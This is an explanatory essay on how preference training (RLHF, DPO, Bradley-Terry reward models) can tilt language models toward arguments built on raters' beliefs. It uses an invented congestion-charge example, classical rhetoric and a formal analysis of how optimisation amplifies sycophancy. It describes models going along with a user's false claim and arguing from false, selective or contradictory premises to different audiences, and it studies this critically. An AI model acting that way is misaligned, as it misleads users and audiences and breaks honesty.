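# Persuasiveness and truthfulness in the arguments of preference-trained language models

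## What preference training rewards in an argument

One stage of training language models such as ChatGPT and Claude relies on judgments of which of two answers is better. The person or AI model making these judgments is called the rater, and preference training is any training that moves a model toward the answers raters chose. It suits tasks such as persuasive writing, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. But a rater may think an argument is good because it starts from something the rater already believes.

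In an invented example, a city is debating a charge on cars that enter its centre, and an official who favours the charge asks a model for a short argument to persuade shopkeepers. The model writes two drafts. Draft A's premise is that most cars in the centre belong to commuters from outside the city, so locals will pay little. Draft B's premise is that the charge will reduce traffic and save shops more in delivery time than it costs them. The city's records support B's premise fairly well and A's hardly at all. The rater, who has always assumed that commuters cause the jams and doubts that any charge reduces traffic, picks A.

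The training data contain the official's request, the two drafts and a mark on A. They don't record why the rater preferred A or whether the rater looked anything up. The mark would be the same whether the reason was A's premise, its tone or its shorter length. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Some early work had raters use an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a binary choice before training, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this loss of intensity as a drawback of the simple format.

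Preference labels also don't record whether an answer is true. This is easy to overlook because researchers call the preferred answer "chosen", which sounds like an endorsement. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers rested on false premises, one would still be chosen.

The purpose of the judgment determines whether the rater was wrong to let a belief about commuters decide it, and developers seldom state that purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers, in which case relying on the belief is a mistake unless the designers share it. They may supply evidence, in which case this rater's choice is poor evidence about traffic but rather good evidence about what people with the rater's views find convincing. Or they may have authority,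 as representatives of the public, to settle how the model should behave. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority, though a representative group might. An instruction like "choose the better argument" is compatible with all three roles, so it doesn't settle how developers should interpret the rater's choice.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information, but it will continue a question as readily as answer it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on requests paired with good responses, and it learns the form of an assistant's answer.

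The next stage, preference training, has two main versions. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which learns from the raters' comparisons to give any answer a single score. They then let the language model write answers, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The newer version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is implicit in DPO and depends on how much more probable the trained model makes the answer than a fixed reference copy does. With the official's two drafts, both versions have much the same effect, pushing the model toward A and away from B.

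In the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program replaces the judge. It checks whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, and rewards the model accordingly.

The proportions of data used at each training stage have changed a lot. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from 2024, used roughly a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek's R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, was trained at large scale on checkable problems, then in a final round that combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Several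 2026 recipes train specialist models separately and then merge their skills into one model.

### How much human comparison is left

In the training recipes that developers publish, less of the feedback comes from humans than the name "human feedback" suggests. Cost is the obvious reason. Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a comparison by a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Anthropic pioneered the use of AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written principle to compare two answers.

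*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, the developers used no judge. They took a large model's answer as chosen and a much smaller model's answer as rejected, assuming that the larger model writes better. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. The developers found that the judged and unjudged pairs improved different skills and worked best together (*Olmo 3*, 2025). No rater's beliefs shaped the unjudged pairs, so any lean in them has to come from differences between the two models that wrote them.

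Checkable rewards have replaced preference training altogether in some work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, reports that developers often skip preference training when they train models for reasoning with checkable answers or for carrying out tasks as agents. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI model uses to grade each answer, fall between the two methods. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all refer to such criteria. For GLM-5's chat and role-play data, the survey lists instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues, but not factual accuracy.

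Lambert judges that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, that companies treat human data as a competitive advantage, and that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. His rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but only slightly biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but more biased. If that is right, replacing people with an AI rater would still leave a bias toward the rater's beliefs, but the bias would consistently reflect one model's beliefs instead of varying from person to person.

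Even with the spread of checkable rewards, drafts about the congestion charge still need a rater of some kind. A program could perhaps check a figure for delivery times, but not which draft is the better argument overall.

### From comparisons to scores

To get from "A beat B" to a number, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

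$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and each answer wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 0.5, $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607 and 1/1.607 is about 0.622, so A wins about 62% of comparisons. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

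The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so no score level stands for "sound" or "true", and the scores only rank the answers on offer. Very different groups of raters can also produce the same gap in scores. In one group, every rater might waver and pick A 62% of the time. In another, 62% of raters might believe the commuter premise and always pick A, while the other 38% reject it and always pick B. Bradley-Terry treats choices as noisy readings of one underlying strength, and on this pair it fits both groups with a gap of about 0.5.

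The gap also doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it. Suppose B's better evidence is worth 0.3 to raters and A's familiar premise is worth 0.8. The comparison yields only the net 0.5, so nobody could tell from this pair alone whether raters ignored the evidence or noticed it but gave more weight to their own convictions. Distinguishing these explanations requires other pairs in which the evidence varies while the familiarity of the premise stays the same, or the reverse.

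A modest gap can still have a large effect when a developer selects hard on the score, so a 62% preference among raters can become a stronger tendency in the model. The simplest method is best-of-N, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as drawing N answers from the model and returning the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose half of a model's drafts start from the commuter premise, and the reward model scores all of those above every other draft. A single draw gives the commuter argument half the time. With N = 8, best-of-N returns it unless all eight drafts lack that premise, which happens 1 time in 256. Real scores overlap far more than in this example, but Shapira and colleagues prove more general conditions under which selection amplifies a trait.

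### The user, the rater and the audience

In the congestion case, an argument can suit the official, the rater or the shopkeepers without suiting the other two. The official is the user who writes the request, and the rater judges the drafts. The shopkeepers, who may never see the model, are the audience the argument is meant to persuade.

Most research on the subject looks at agreement with the user, which it calls sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. They note that others also use the word for flattery, or for matching the user's stance where no error is involved. The narrower sense is more useful here, since an assistant does nothing wrong by agreeing with a user who is right. If the official had written "since the charge will cost shops nothing" and the model had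 repeated the claim, that would have been sycophancy. Draft A is different because its premise about who drives the cars matched a belief of the rater's, and the official had expressed no view on that question.

An argument that the rater prefers won't necessarily persuade its audience either. The shopkeepers may be sure that the cars outside belong to their own customers, in which case A will annoy them. Nobody asked the shopkeepers, so the rater's choice is at best a guess about how they would react.

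The roles get mixed up partly because the same person is often both user and rater. In many data-collection schemes, the rater types the prompt, reads two answers and picks one. An answer that agrees with the user then also agrees with the rater, and the data cannot separate the two. Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons raters might reward agreement with a mistaken prompt. A rater may favour the kinder or more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it, which they call self-agreement. They conjecture, but do not test, that if self-agreement contributes much, models trained on comparisons by the people who wrote the prompts should be more sycophantic than models trained on comparisons by others. Lambert lists the choice between these two kinds of rater among the field's open questions, and adds that separating the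 roles is difficult in a long conversation because the person typing usually has to pick an answer before the exchange can go on.

Separate raters would weaken the link between user and rater, but they would still have beliefs of their own. If most of them assume that commuters cause traffic jams, training could teach a model to argue from that premise for everyone, including users who think it false. Unlike a sycophantic model, whose answers shift with the user, this model could give every user the same slanted argument, and a test that varies only what the user says would not detect the slant.

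The common tests of sycophancy centre on the user. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on three open models, measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with opinions the user has stated, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. They found that most of the measured sycophancy was already in place before preference training began, which is a reason not to blame raters for everything agreeable in a model. The finding does not settle whether raters' beliefs shape the premises a model argues from, because none of the three tests measures that, and Draft A could pass them all.

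Three questions remain, and the published evidence addresses some better than others. The first is whether raters prefer arguments from premises they already hold, and whether training passes that preference on to the model. The second is whether arguing from premises people already accept is a fault at all. The official did ask for something that would win shopkeepers over, and persuaders have always started from what their listeners accept. The objection is stronger when the premise is false or when a better one was available. The third is how to measure any tilt toward raters' beliefs, since a single choice between A and B reflects belief, evidence and style together, and the facts about a disputed policy are often part of the dispute.

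## Arguing from premises the audience accepts and arguing from true premises

Draft A in the congestion case blames commuters because people already blame them. It may be a competent reply to the official's request. Whether it is also a bad argument depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. An argument from accepted premises starts from claims the speaker chose because the audience already believes them, whether or not they are true. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. An argument can have one of these properties, both, or neither.

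### Belief, knowledge and concession

The classic complaint about persuasion, that it can produce belief without knowledge, comes from Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, defines his art as the ability to persuade judges, councillors and the popular assembly. Socrates gets him to agree that knowledge differs from belief because only belief can be false, and that persuasion can produce either. A teacher of arithmetic persuades pupils by instructing them, but Gorgias concedes that speeches in the law courts produce only belief. Socrates adds that a speaker could hardly teach such a crowd about weighty matters in a short time.

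Gorgias boasts that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept treatment when the doctor couldn't, and that a rhetorician would beat a doctor in a contest before the assembly for the post of physician. Socrates answers that the rhetorician is more convincing only to people who don't know medicine. The patients correctly came to believe that they should take the medicine, but the same skill could have put an impostor in the physician's post, so the patients' agreement was no evidence about medicine. Similarly, the shopkeepers' agreement with Draft A would be no evidence about traffic, even if the charge is a good idea.

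Aristotle's *Topics* distinguishes demonstration from dialectical reasoning solely by their premises. A demonstration starts from premises that are true and primary, or that derive from such premises, while dialectical reasoning starts from opinions that people generally accept. In both cases, the conclusion must follow necessarily. As George's *Dialectic and Proof in Topics 1.2* explains, Aristotle thought dialectic useful for training, ordinary conversation, and raising difficulties on both sides of a philosophical question to find out more easily which points are true, among other things. He applies the idea to speeches in his *Rhetoric*. Because what is persuasive is always persuasive to somebody, he says speakers should draw on what their particular hearers accept, though he adds that they shouldn't persuade people of what is wrong.

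John Locke distinguishes these two kinds of argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), where he describes four ways people try to win assent. They cite an authority whom the listener would be ashamed to contradict, demand that the listener accept a proof or produce a better one, or "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", which Locke calls *argumentum ad hominem*. (The phrase now usually means a personal attack, which ICAR's *Ad hominem* explains is a different thing.) Locke holds that only the fourth way, using proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability, advances anyone toward knowledge. His reason is that showing someone to be wrong does not show that their opponent is right. He allows that being shown to be wrong may make a person readier to receive the truth, but says the truth has to come from proofs and from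 the nature of things.

In the congestion case, someone using Locke's *ad hominem* would tell the shopkeepers, "You think commuters cause the jams, so you should want commuters to pay." The shopkeepers would learn what their own belief commits them to, but not who drives the cars.

### A worked example with two premises

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two standards can diverge. In it, revised versions of both drafts conclude that the charge will leave the shops better off. Draft A's premises are that the charge will fall mostly on commuters from outside the city, and that any charge falling mostly on such commuters leaves the shops better off. Draft B's premises are that the charge will reduce traffic, and that any charge that reduces traffic saves shops more than it costs them. Both arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

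Suppose the shopkeepers share the rater's opinions and give each of A's premises a probability of 0.9. If the premises are independent, so that learning one would not change anybody's confidence in the other, the probability that both hold is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

The conclusion holds whenever both premises do, and it might hold for some other reason too. The shopkeepers should therefore be at least 81% confident that the charge will help them. Now suppose the evidence supports the general claim about such charges at 0.9 but the claim about who will pay at only 0.3. On the evidence, Draft A guarantees only

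$$0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$$

This is a minimum. Draft A gives no reason to go above 27%, but the charge's actual chance of helping the shops may be higher.

For Draft B the figures are reversed. The evidence supports each premise at 0.9, which guarantees the conclusion at least 0.81. But the shopkeepers doubt that any charge reduces traffic and give that premise 0.3, so their minimum for the conclusion is 0.27. They will rate A well above B, and so will a rater who shares their beliefs. Nobody has made a mistake in logic, and a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions follow would pass both drafts.

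The result doesn't depend much on assuming the premises are independent. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is the sum of the two premises' probabilities minus one, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.81 and 0.27.

It matters that the drafts argue for the same conclusion. If Draft B had argued that the charge would leave the shops no better off, the shopkeepers' figures would commit them to a probability of at least 0.81 for one claim and at least 0.27 for its opposite. Those add up to 1.08, and consistent beliefs can't exceed 1, though people who judge arguments one at a time may well be inconsistent in this way. In the coherent version of the example, Draft A leads the shopkeepers to a view of the charge that Draft B's evidence supports, but gives them a bad reason for it. They lose that reason when the first month's payments turn out to come mostly from local drivers.

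### False premises, selective premises and invalid inferences

Draft A in the example relies on a premise that is probably false, and someone with the city's records could catch the error. Accuracy, the share of an argument's checkable factual claims that are correct, measures this kind of fault fairly directly.

It misses arguments that are true but selective. Suppose Draft C correctly reports that shop takings rose in the year after a neighbouring city introduced a charge, but leaves out that takings rose just as much in cities without one. Draft C is perfectly accurate and close to worthless as an argument. Omission weakens an argument this way mainly when the inference is only probable. In a valid argument, a further fact can lower confidence in a premise, but it can't break the link between the premises and the conclusion. In Draft C, the omitted fact removes nearly all the support that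 the premise gave.

Locke made a related point against the syllogism, the standard form of valid argument in the logic of his day. He thought people should judge probable matters by weighing all the proofs and circumstances on both sides, but that a syllogism leads them to pursue one assumed probability until they lose sight of the question.

An argument can also have true premises, leave out nothing important and still fail because the conclusion doesn't follow. The original Draft A also had this fault. It inferred "locals will pay little" from "most of the cars belong to commuters", but a local who drives in every day pays the full charge no matter how many commuters pay it. An audience may miss the fault because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they find believable, and a fact-checker may miss it because none of the sentences is false.

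### When a speaker can use a premise without believing it

Pointing out an inconsistency is the clearest legitimate case. Suppose a shopkeeper objects that a council should never charge for the use of a street, but also wants market traders to pay for their pitches. A council official can point out the conflict while believing neither claim. According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Galileo used "ad hominem" for arguments from premises that the opponent accepts and the arguer doesn't, and logic textbooks into the nineteenth century did not suggest that such arguments were fallacious. Longaker found in *The Unethical Ad Hominem* that Locke put up with arguments from an opponent's concessions in his public disputes over religious toleration, and objected on ethical grounds only to guilt by association.

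The official hasn't shown that the charge is a good idea, though. The shopkeeper has to give something up, and it could be the pitch fees.

Finding common ground is also unobjectionable when the speaker believes the shared premise and has good reason to. Aristotle recommended dialectic for conversation partly because it lets us reason with people from their own opinions instead of opinions foreign to them. Arguing from a premise the speaker doesn't share is more delicate. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture. He wanted citizens to settle basic political questions by public reason, using reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could all accept, but some citizens' deepest beliefs seem to rule that out. A secular citizen might then try to show a religious neighbour that the neighbour's own faith supports freedom of religion. Rawls required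 the speaker to say openly that they don't assert the premises and to explain why they are arguing from them.

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops the idea and defends it against objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the epistemic authority of the person doing the reasoning. Rawls's condition largely answers the charge of insincerity, because a speaker who has disowned a premise isn't pretending to believe it. It helps less with the objection about authority, because a candid outsider can still misread a religion, and believers have some reason to distrust a stranger's account of what their faith requires. The objection about imperialism seems to me to fall between these two, or at least to depend on how much pressure the outsider can exert.

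Teachers sometimes argue from their pupils' mistakes, although Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* says that teaching arguments proceed from the principles of the subject and not from the learner's opinions. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy proposes doubling the sides, and Socrates has him work out that this gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. Socrates starts from the boy's false belief in order to correct it. Draft A also starts from a belief its audience holds, in this case a doubtful one, but it leaves the shopkeepers' belief in place and probably strengthens it.

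### When such an argument misleads

An argument from premises the audience accepts is honest if the speaker believes those premises or admits to not believing them, leaves out nothing that would overturn the conclusion, and could let each audience hear what the others heard.

Suppose the official has read the records, knows that most of the drivers are local, and sends out Draft A anyway. Shopkeepers reasonably assume that the city has grounds for what it tells them. The official could have followed Rawls and written: "Many of you think commuters cause the jams. I don't, but if you're right, you have a reason to support the charge." That would be honest but presumably less persuasive, and any persuasive advantage Draft A has over it comes from hiding what the official believes.

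It is harder to say when a language model disbelieves a premise. One workable substitute is to ask the model who drives the cars in the centre, in a separate conversation where it has no argument to write. If it answers that most of the drivers are local but still writes Draft A for the official, its argument contradicts its neutral answer. If it names commuters both times, the problem looks more like an ordinary factual error. Preference training could in principle produce either result, and fact-checking Draft A alone wouldn't distinguish them.

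Every short argument leaves out most facts, so only some omissions should count against it. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would change a fair-minded listener's view of the conclusion. Draft C leaves out the takings in cities without a charge, which would change that listener's view.

It can also be honest to give different listeners different premises. The official may tell shopkeepers about deliveries and parents about cleaner air, provided both claims are true and neither message hides a serious drawback. But if the official tells shopkeepers that commuters will pay nearly all of the charge, and tells a commuters' association that commuters will pay hardly any of it, at least one audience has heard something false. Anyone who compares the two messages can see this without knowing who drives the cars. Somebody at a public meeting would probably notice the contradiction, but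 users who talk to a model separately have no chance to notice one unless a researcher collects and compares the answers.

### Experiments on moral reframing

Psychologists have tested one way of arguing from what an audience accepts, called moral reframing. The persuader argues for the same policy but appeals to a different moral value. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, ran six studies in the United States, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this theory, liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

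They first checked whether people reframe their arguments without prompting. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered those who succeeded entry to a $50 draw. Only 9% appealed to the more conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones and 34% contradicted a conservative value. Of 84 conservatives who wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values and 70% to conservative ones.

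The other four studies measured persuasion. In each, roughly 260 to 310 people read a short article, then rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale. The differences below are estimates for people one standard deviation more conservative or more liberal than the average participant.

| Policy | Audience | Reframed argument | Compared with | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
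| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness argument | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people advance | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
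| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | The same loyalty argument | Article on the history of skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Article on the history of ties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

Half a point on a five-point scale is a large shift for one short article on a contested issue, but several of the intervals come close to zero. The purity article was also meant to promote universal health care in general, and the estimate for that was 0.26, with an interval that includes zero. The samples also leaned liberal. In the health-care study, a participant one standard deviation to the right of average scored about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant moderate, so "conservatives" there includes people only a little right of centre. Feinberg and Willer acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes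 lasted or withstood counter-arguments.

The military study is the most directly relevant to truth. Liberals who read the fairness article agreed 0.63 points more strongly with statements such as that the military helps reduce inequality in the United States, and the statistical analysis suggested that this change accounted for their greater support. Feinberg and Willer interpret the change as a better fit between the policy and the readers' values. But whether the military reduces inequality is at least partly a factual question, and the experiment did not depend on the answer. The article connected a value liberals already held to a factual claim they may not have believed, and increased their agreement with the claim. Reframing an argument in terms of an audience's values can therefore introduce doubtful factual claims, even when the values are sincere and widely shared.

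The same study separated measured persuasion, the change an argument causes in people's attitudes, from how persuasive people say the argument is. Liberals rated the fairness article 0.93 points more persuasive than the loyalty article, and their support for military spending was 0.52 points higher after the fairness article.

Feinberg and Willer showed other people a reframed argument and an ordinary one, and asked which would better persuade the other side. Of the liberals, 64% picked the reframed one, as did 85% of the conservatives. But a fifth of the liberals who picked it said they wouldn't send it, perhaps because, like Rawls, they had scruples about appealing to values they didn't share.

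Feinberg and Willer (2019) concluded in a review that moral framing was effective, especially in politics. Later replications have weakened the case, at least for environmental messages. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, fixed their plan in advance and gave 705 American adults either a plain environmental message or one that stressed loyalty, authority or purity. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than the plain one did. Most readers in a pilot had correctly identified the value in each message, so the wording wasn't too subtle to notice. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated a study that had found an effect, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues,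 2016). In two studies, they found that conservative framing did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives.

These are not direct replications of the four policy experiments in the table, and there is positive evidence elsewhere. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports that effect in two experiments with 4,138 people.

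The results may be mixed because persuaders guess wrongly what their audience values. In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026 preprint) asked participants for their most important moral value instead of inferring it from their politics. Most liberals and most conservatives named care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's top value had modest positive effects across the political spectrum, but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. If this holds up, a wrong guess about shopkeepers' values could make Draft A less persuasive than an untailored argument.

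### Whether every argument has to start from what the hearer accepts

A defender of Draft A can reply that all arguments start from accepted premises, because an argument from premises the hearer rejects won't persuade them. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca hold in *The New Rhetoric* that argumentation aims at the agreement of its audience and is therefore relative to that audience throughout.

I think this is right about where arguments begin. It excuses choosing, from among the true and relevant premises, the ones that shopkeepers already know, and talking to them about deliveries before air quality. It doesn't excuse asserting something false, because an argument that needs a shared starting point doesn't need that particular one.

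Draft B could start one step further back, from a premise the shopkeepers accept. They doubt that the charge will reduce traffic, but they may well trust the city's traffic counts, or a count from a similar city that they can check. If an extra paragraph about those counts raises their confidence in the premise from 0.3 to 0.8, their minimum confidence in B's conclusion rises from 0.27 to 0.72, close to what A offered. The draft would be longer and take more effort to read. Sometimes no such starting point exists, for instance when an audience distrusts every source of traffic data, and an honest speaker may then have to accept failing to persuade them.

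Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also ask more of an argument than success with a given audience. In a passage quoted in *Perelman's universal audience between norms and facts* (2002), they call argumentation "persuasive" if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and "convincing" if it claims the agreement of every rational being, the "universal audience". The second standard would count against Draft A, since a rational person who had read the records would reject its premise. But the speaker constructs the universal audience, as they accept, and it isn't fixed. A speaker who has always blamed commuters may imagine that every reasonable person does. The people who compare answers for a developer are a particular audience in the same sense, and a developer who uses a reward model to turn their choices into one score for all users is treating their agreement as if it were everybody's.

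## Formal models: how raters' beliefs enter the reward

A bias can enter when a developer fits a reward model to raters' comparisons, and it can grow when the developer trains the language model against that reward. Shapira and colleagues analyse the second step first. They take the reward as given and work out how optimisation changes the model's answers, then ask which patterns in raters' choices would produce a reward that favours agreement with the user. Although they focus on agreement, their analysis of optimisation holds for any feature of an answer, including the premise of its argument.

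Suppose the official now writes, "Since the charge will cost shops nothing, help me win the shopkeepers over", and the claim is false. An answer can go along with the claim ($A = 1$) or correct it ($A = 0$). Before preference training, the model goes along with it 40% of the time. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as the average of $A$ over prompts like this one, where the user has signalled a false belief, so errors made without such a signal don't count.

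### How optimisation reweights the model's answers

In RLHF, the developer looks for the distribution of answers $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original, or base, model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward, and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the base model. The constant $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes movement cheaper, so training pushes the model further toward high-scoring answers. The exact solution for a given prompt is

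$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this ideal solution, the trained model never writes an answer that the base model couldn't have written. Training only changes how often each answer comes up.

Suppose the reward model scores every answer that goes along with the official at 1.0 and every correction at 0.5, and that $\beta = 2$.

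| Answer | Share before | Score | Weight $e^{2r}$ | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes along with the claim | 40% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 64% |
| Corrects the claim | 60% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 36% |

The products add up to $Z = 4.59$, and 2.96 divided by 4.59 is about 0.64, so agreement with the false claim has risen from 40% to 64%.

The first theorem in the paper turns this calculation into a general rule. The change in agreement is

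$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than the others. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance equals the share of agreeing answers, times the share of correcting answers, times the difference between their average weights. Here that is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times (7.39 - 2.72)$, or 1.12, and dividing by 4.59 gives the same rise of 24 points. To find out whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall, one averages these changes over all the prompts that carry a false belief, so a rise on some prompts can offset a fall on others.

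The proof also holds if $A$ marks something other than agreement with a user, such as whether a draft blames commuters for the traffic. If drafts that blame commuters carry larger weights, optimisation will produce more of them, even for an official who has said nothing about commuters.

### Average scores and rare high scores

When the optimisation pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$. Under this approximation, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections, and the rise is roughly $\beta$ times the two shares times the gap in average scores. In the example, this is $\beta \times 0.24 \times 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation gives an increase of 1.2 points, the same as the exact formula gives. At $\beta = 5$, the approximation gives 60 points, which would bring agreement to 100%, while the exact figure is 89%.

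The gap in average scores can even wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few exceptional answers can outweigh all the rest. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where rare, very high-scoring corrections reverse a rise in agreement. The opposite case, where the rare high scores go to agreeing answers, is more worrying. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5, perhaps because they are unusually well written. Corrections then have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, so a developer who compared only averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy. If 40% of answers agree before training, agreement does fall to about 37% at $\beta = 0.2$, but it rises to about 67% at $\beta = 1$.

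Best-of-N has its own version of the rule. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The change in agreement is then

$$N \, \mathrm{Cov}(A,\, U^{N-1})$$

If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, best-of-4 would return a correction only when all four draws were corrections. This would happen with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%, so agreement would reach 87%. The result would be the same if the agreeing answers scored 0.01 higher instead of 0.5, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. RLHF also depends on the size of the gap, and with a gap of 0.01 and $\beta = 2$ it would raise agreement by only about half a percentage point. Taking the best of several answers can therefore amplify a very slight bias in the reward if the bias is consistent.

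### Why a confident model hardly moves

The product of the two shares explains why the same reward can change one model a great deal and another hardly at all. At a base rate of 40%, the product is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. If the base model agrees with the official only 1% of the time, the product is about 0.01, and the scores that raised agreement from 40% to 64% raise it from 1% to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues note that there is almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. A model that almost always agrees also changes little, because its agreement can't rise much further.

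A model's confidence offers less protection against strong selection. If answers that agree with the rater always outscored corrections, best-of-64 would return an agreeing answer 47% of the time from the model that agrees in 1% of its answers, because even a rare answer has 64 chances to appear.

A tilted reward has most effect when the base model's answers vary from draft to draft, as its choice of premise probably does in arguments about policy. A model asked to defend a congestion charge can plausibly begin with commuters, deliveries or air quality, whereas one asked for the capital of France will seldom write anything but Paris.

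### From raters' comparisons to a gap in reward

Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. To find the source of that bias, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers help to rank those answers against each other, but only mixed pairs can show how agreeing answers should score relative to correcting ones.

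For each mixed pair, take the probability $p$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average the results over all mixed pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

This is the mixed-pair bias statistic for the Bradley-Terry model. If some set of scores reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly, and the reward model has learned those scores, $B$ equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. In the running example, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time on every mixed pair. With $\beta = 2$, this preference raises the model's agreement from 40% to 64%. With $\beta = 4$, it would raise agreement to 83%.

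One might expect $B$ to be positive whenever a majority of raters prefer agreement, but it needn't be. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are competent, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is fawning, and beats a correction only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of mixed comparisons. But the log-odds of 60% are only about 0.41, while the log-odds of 1% are about −4.6, so

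$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.6) \approx -0.09$$

The learned reward will on average be slightly lower for agreement than for correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how large the majority is, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero.

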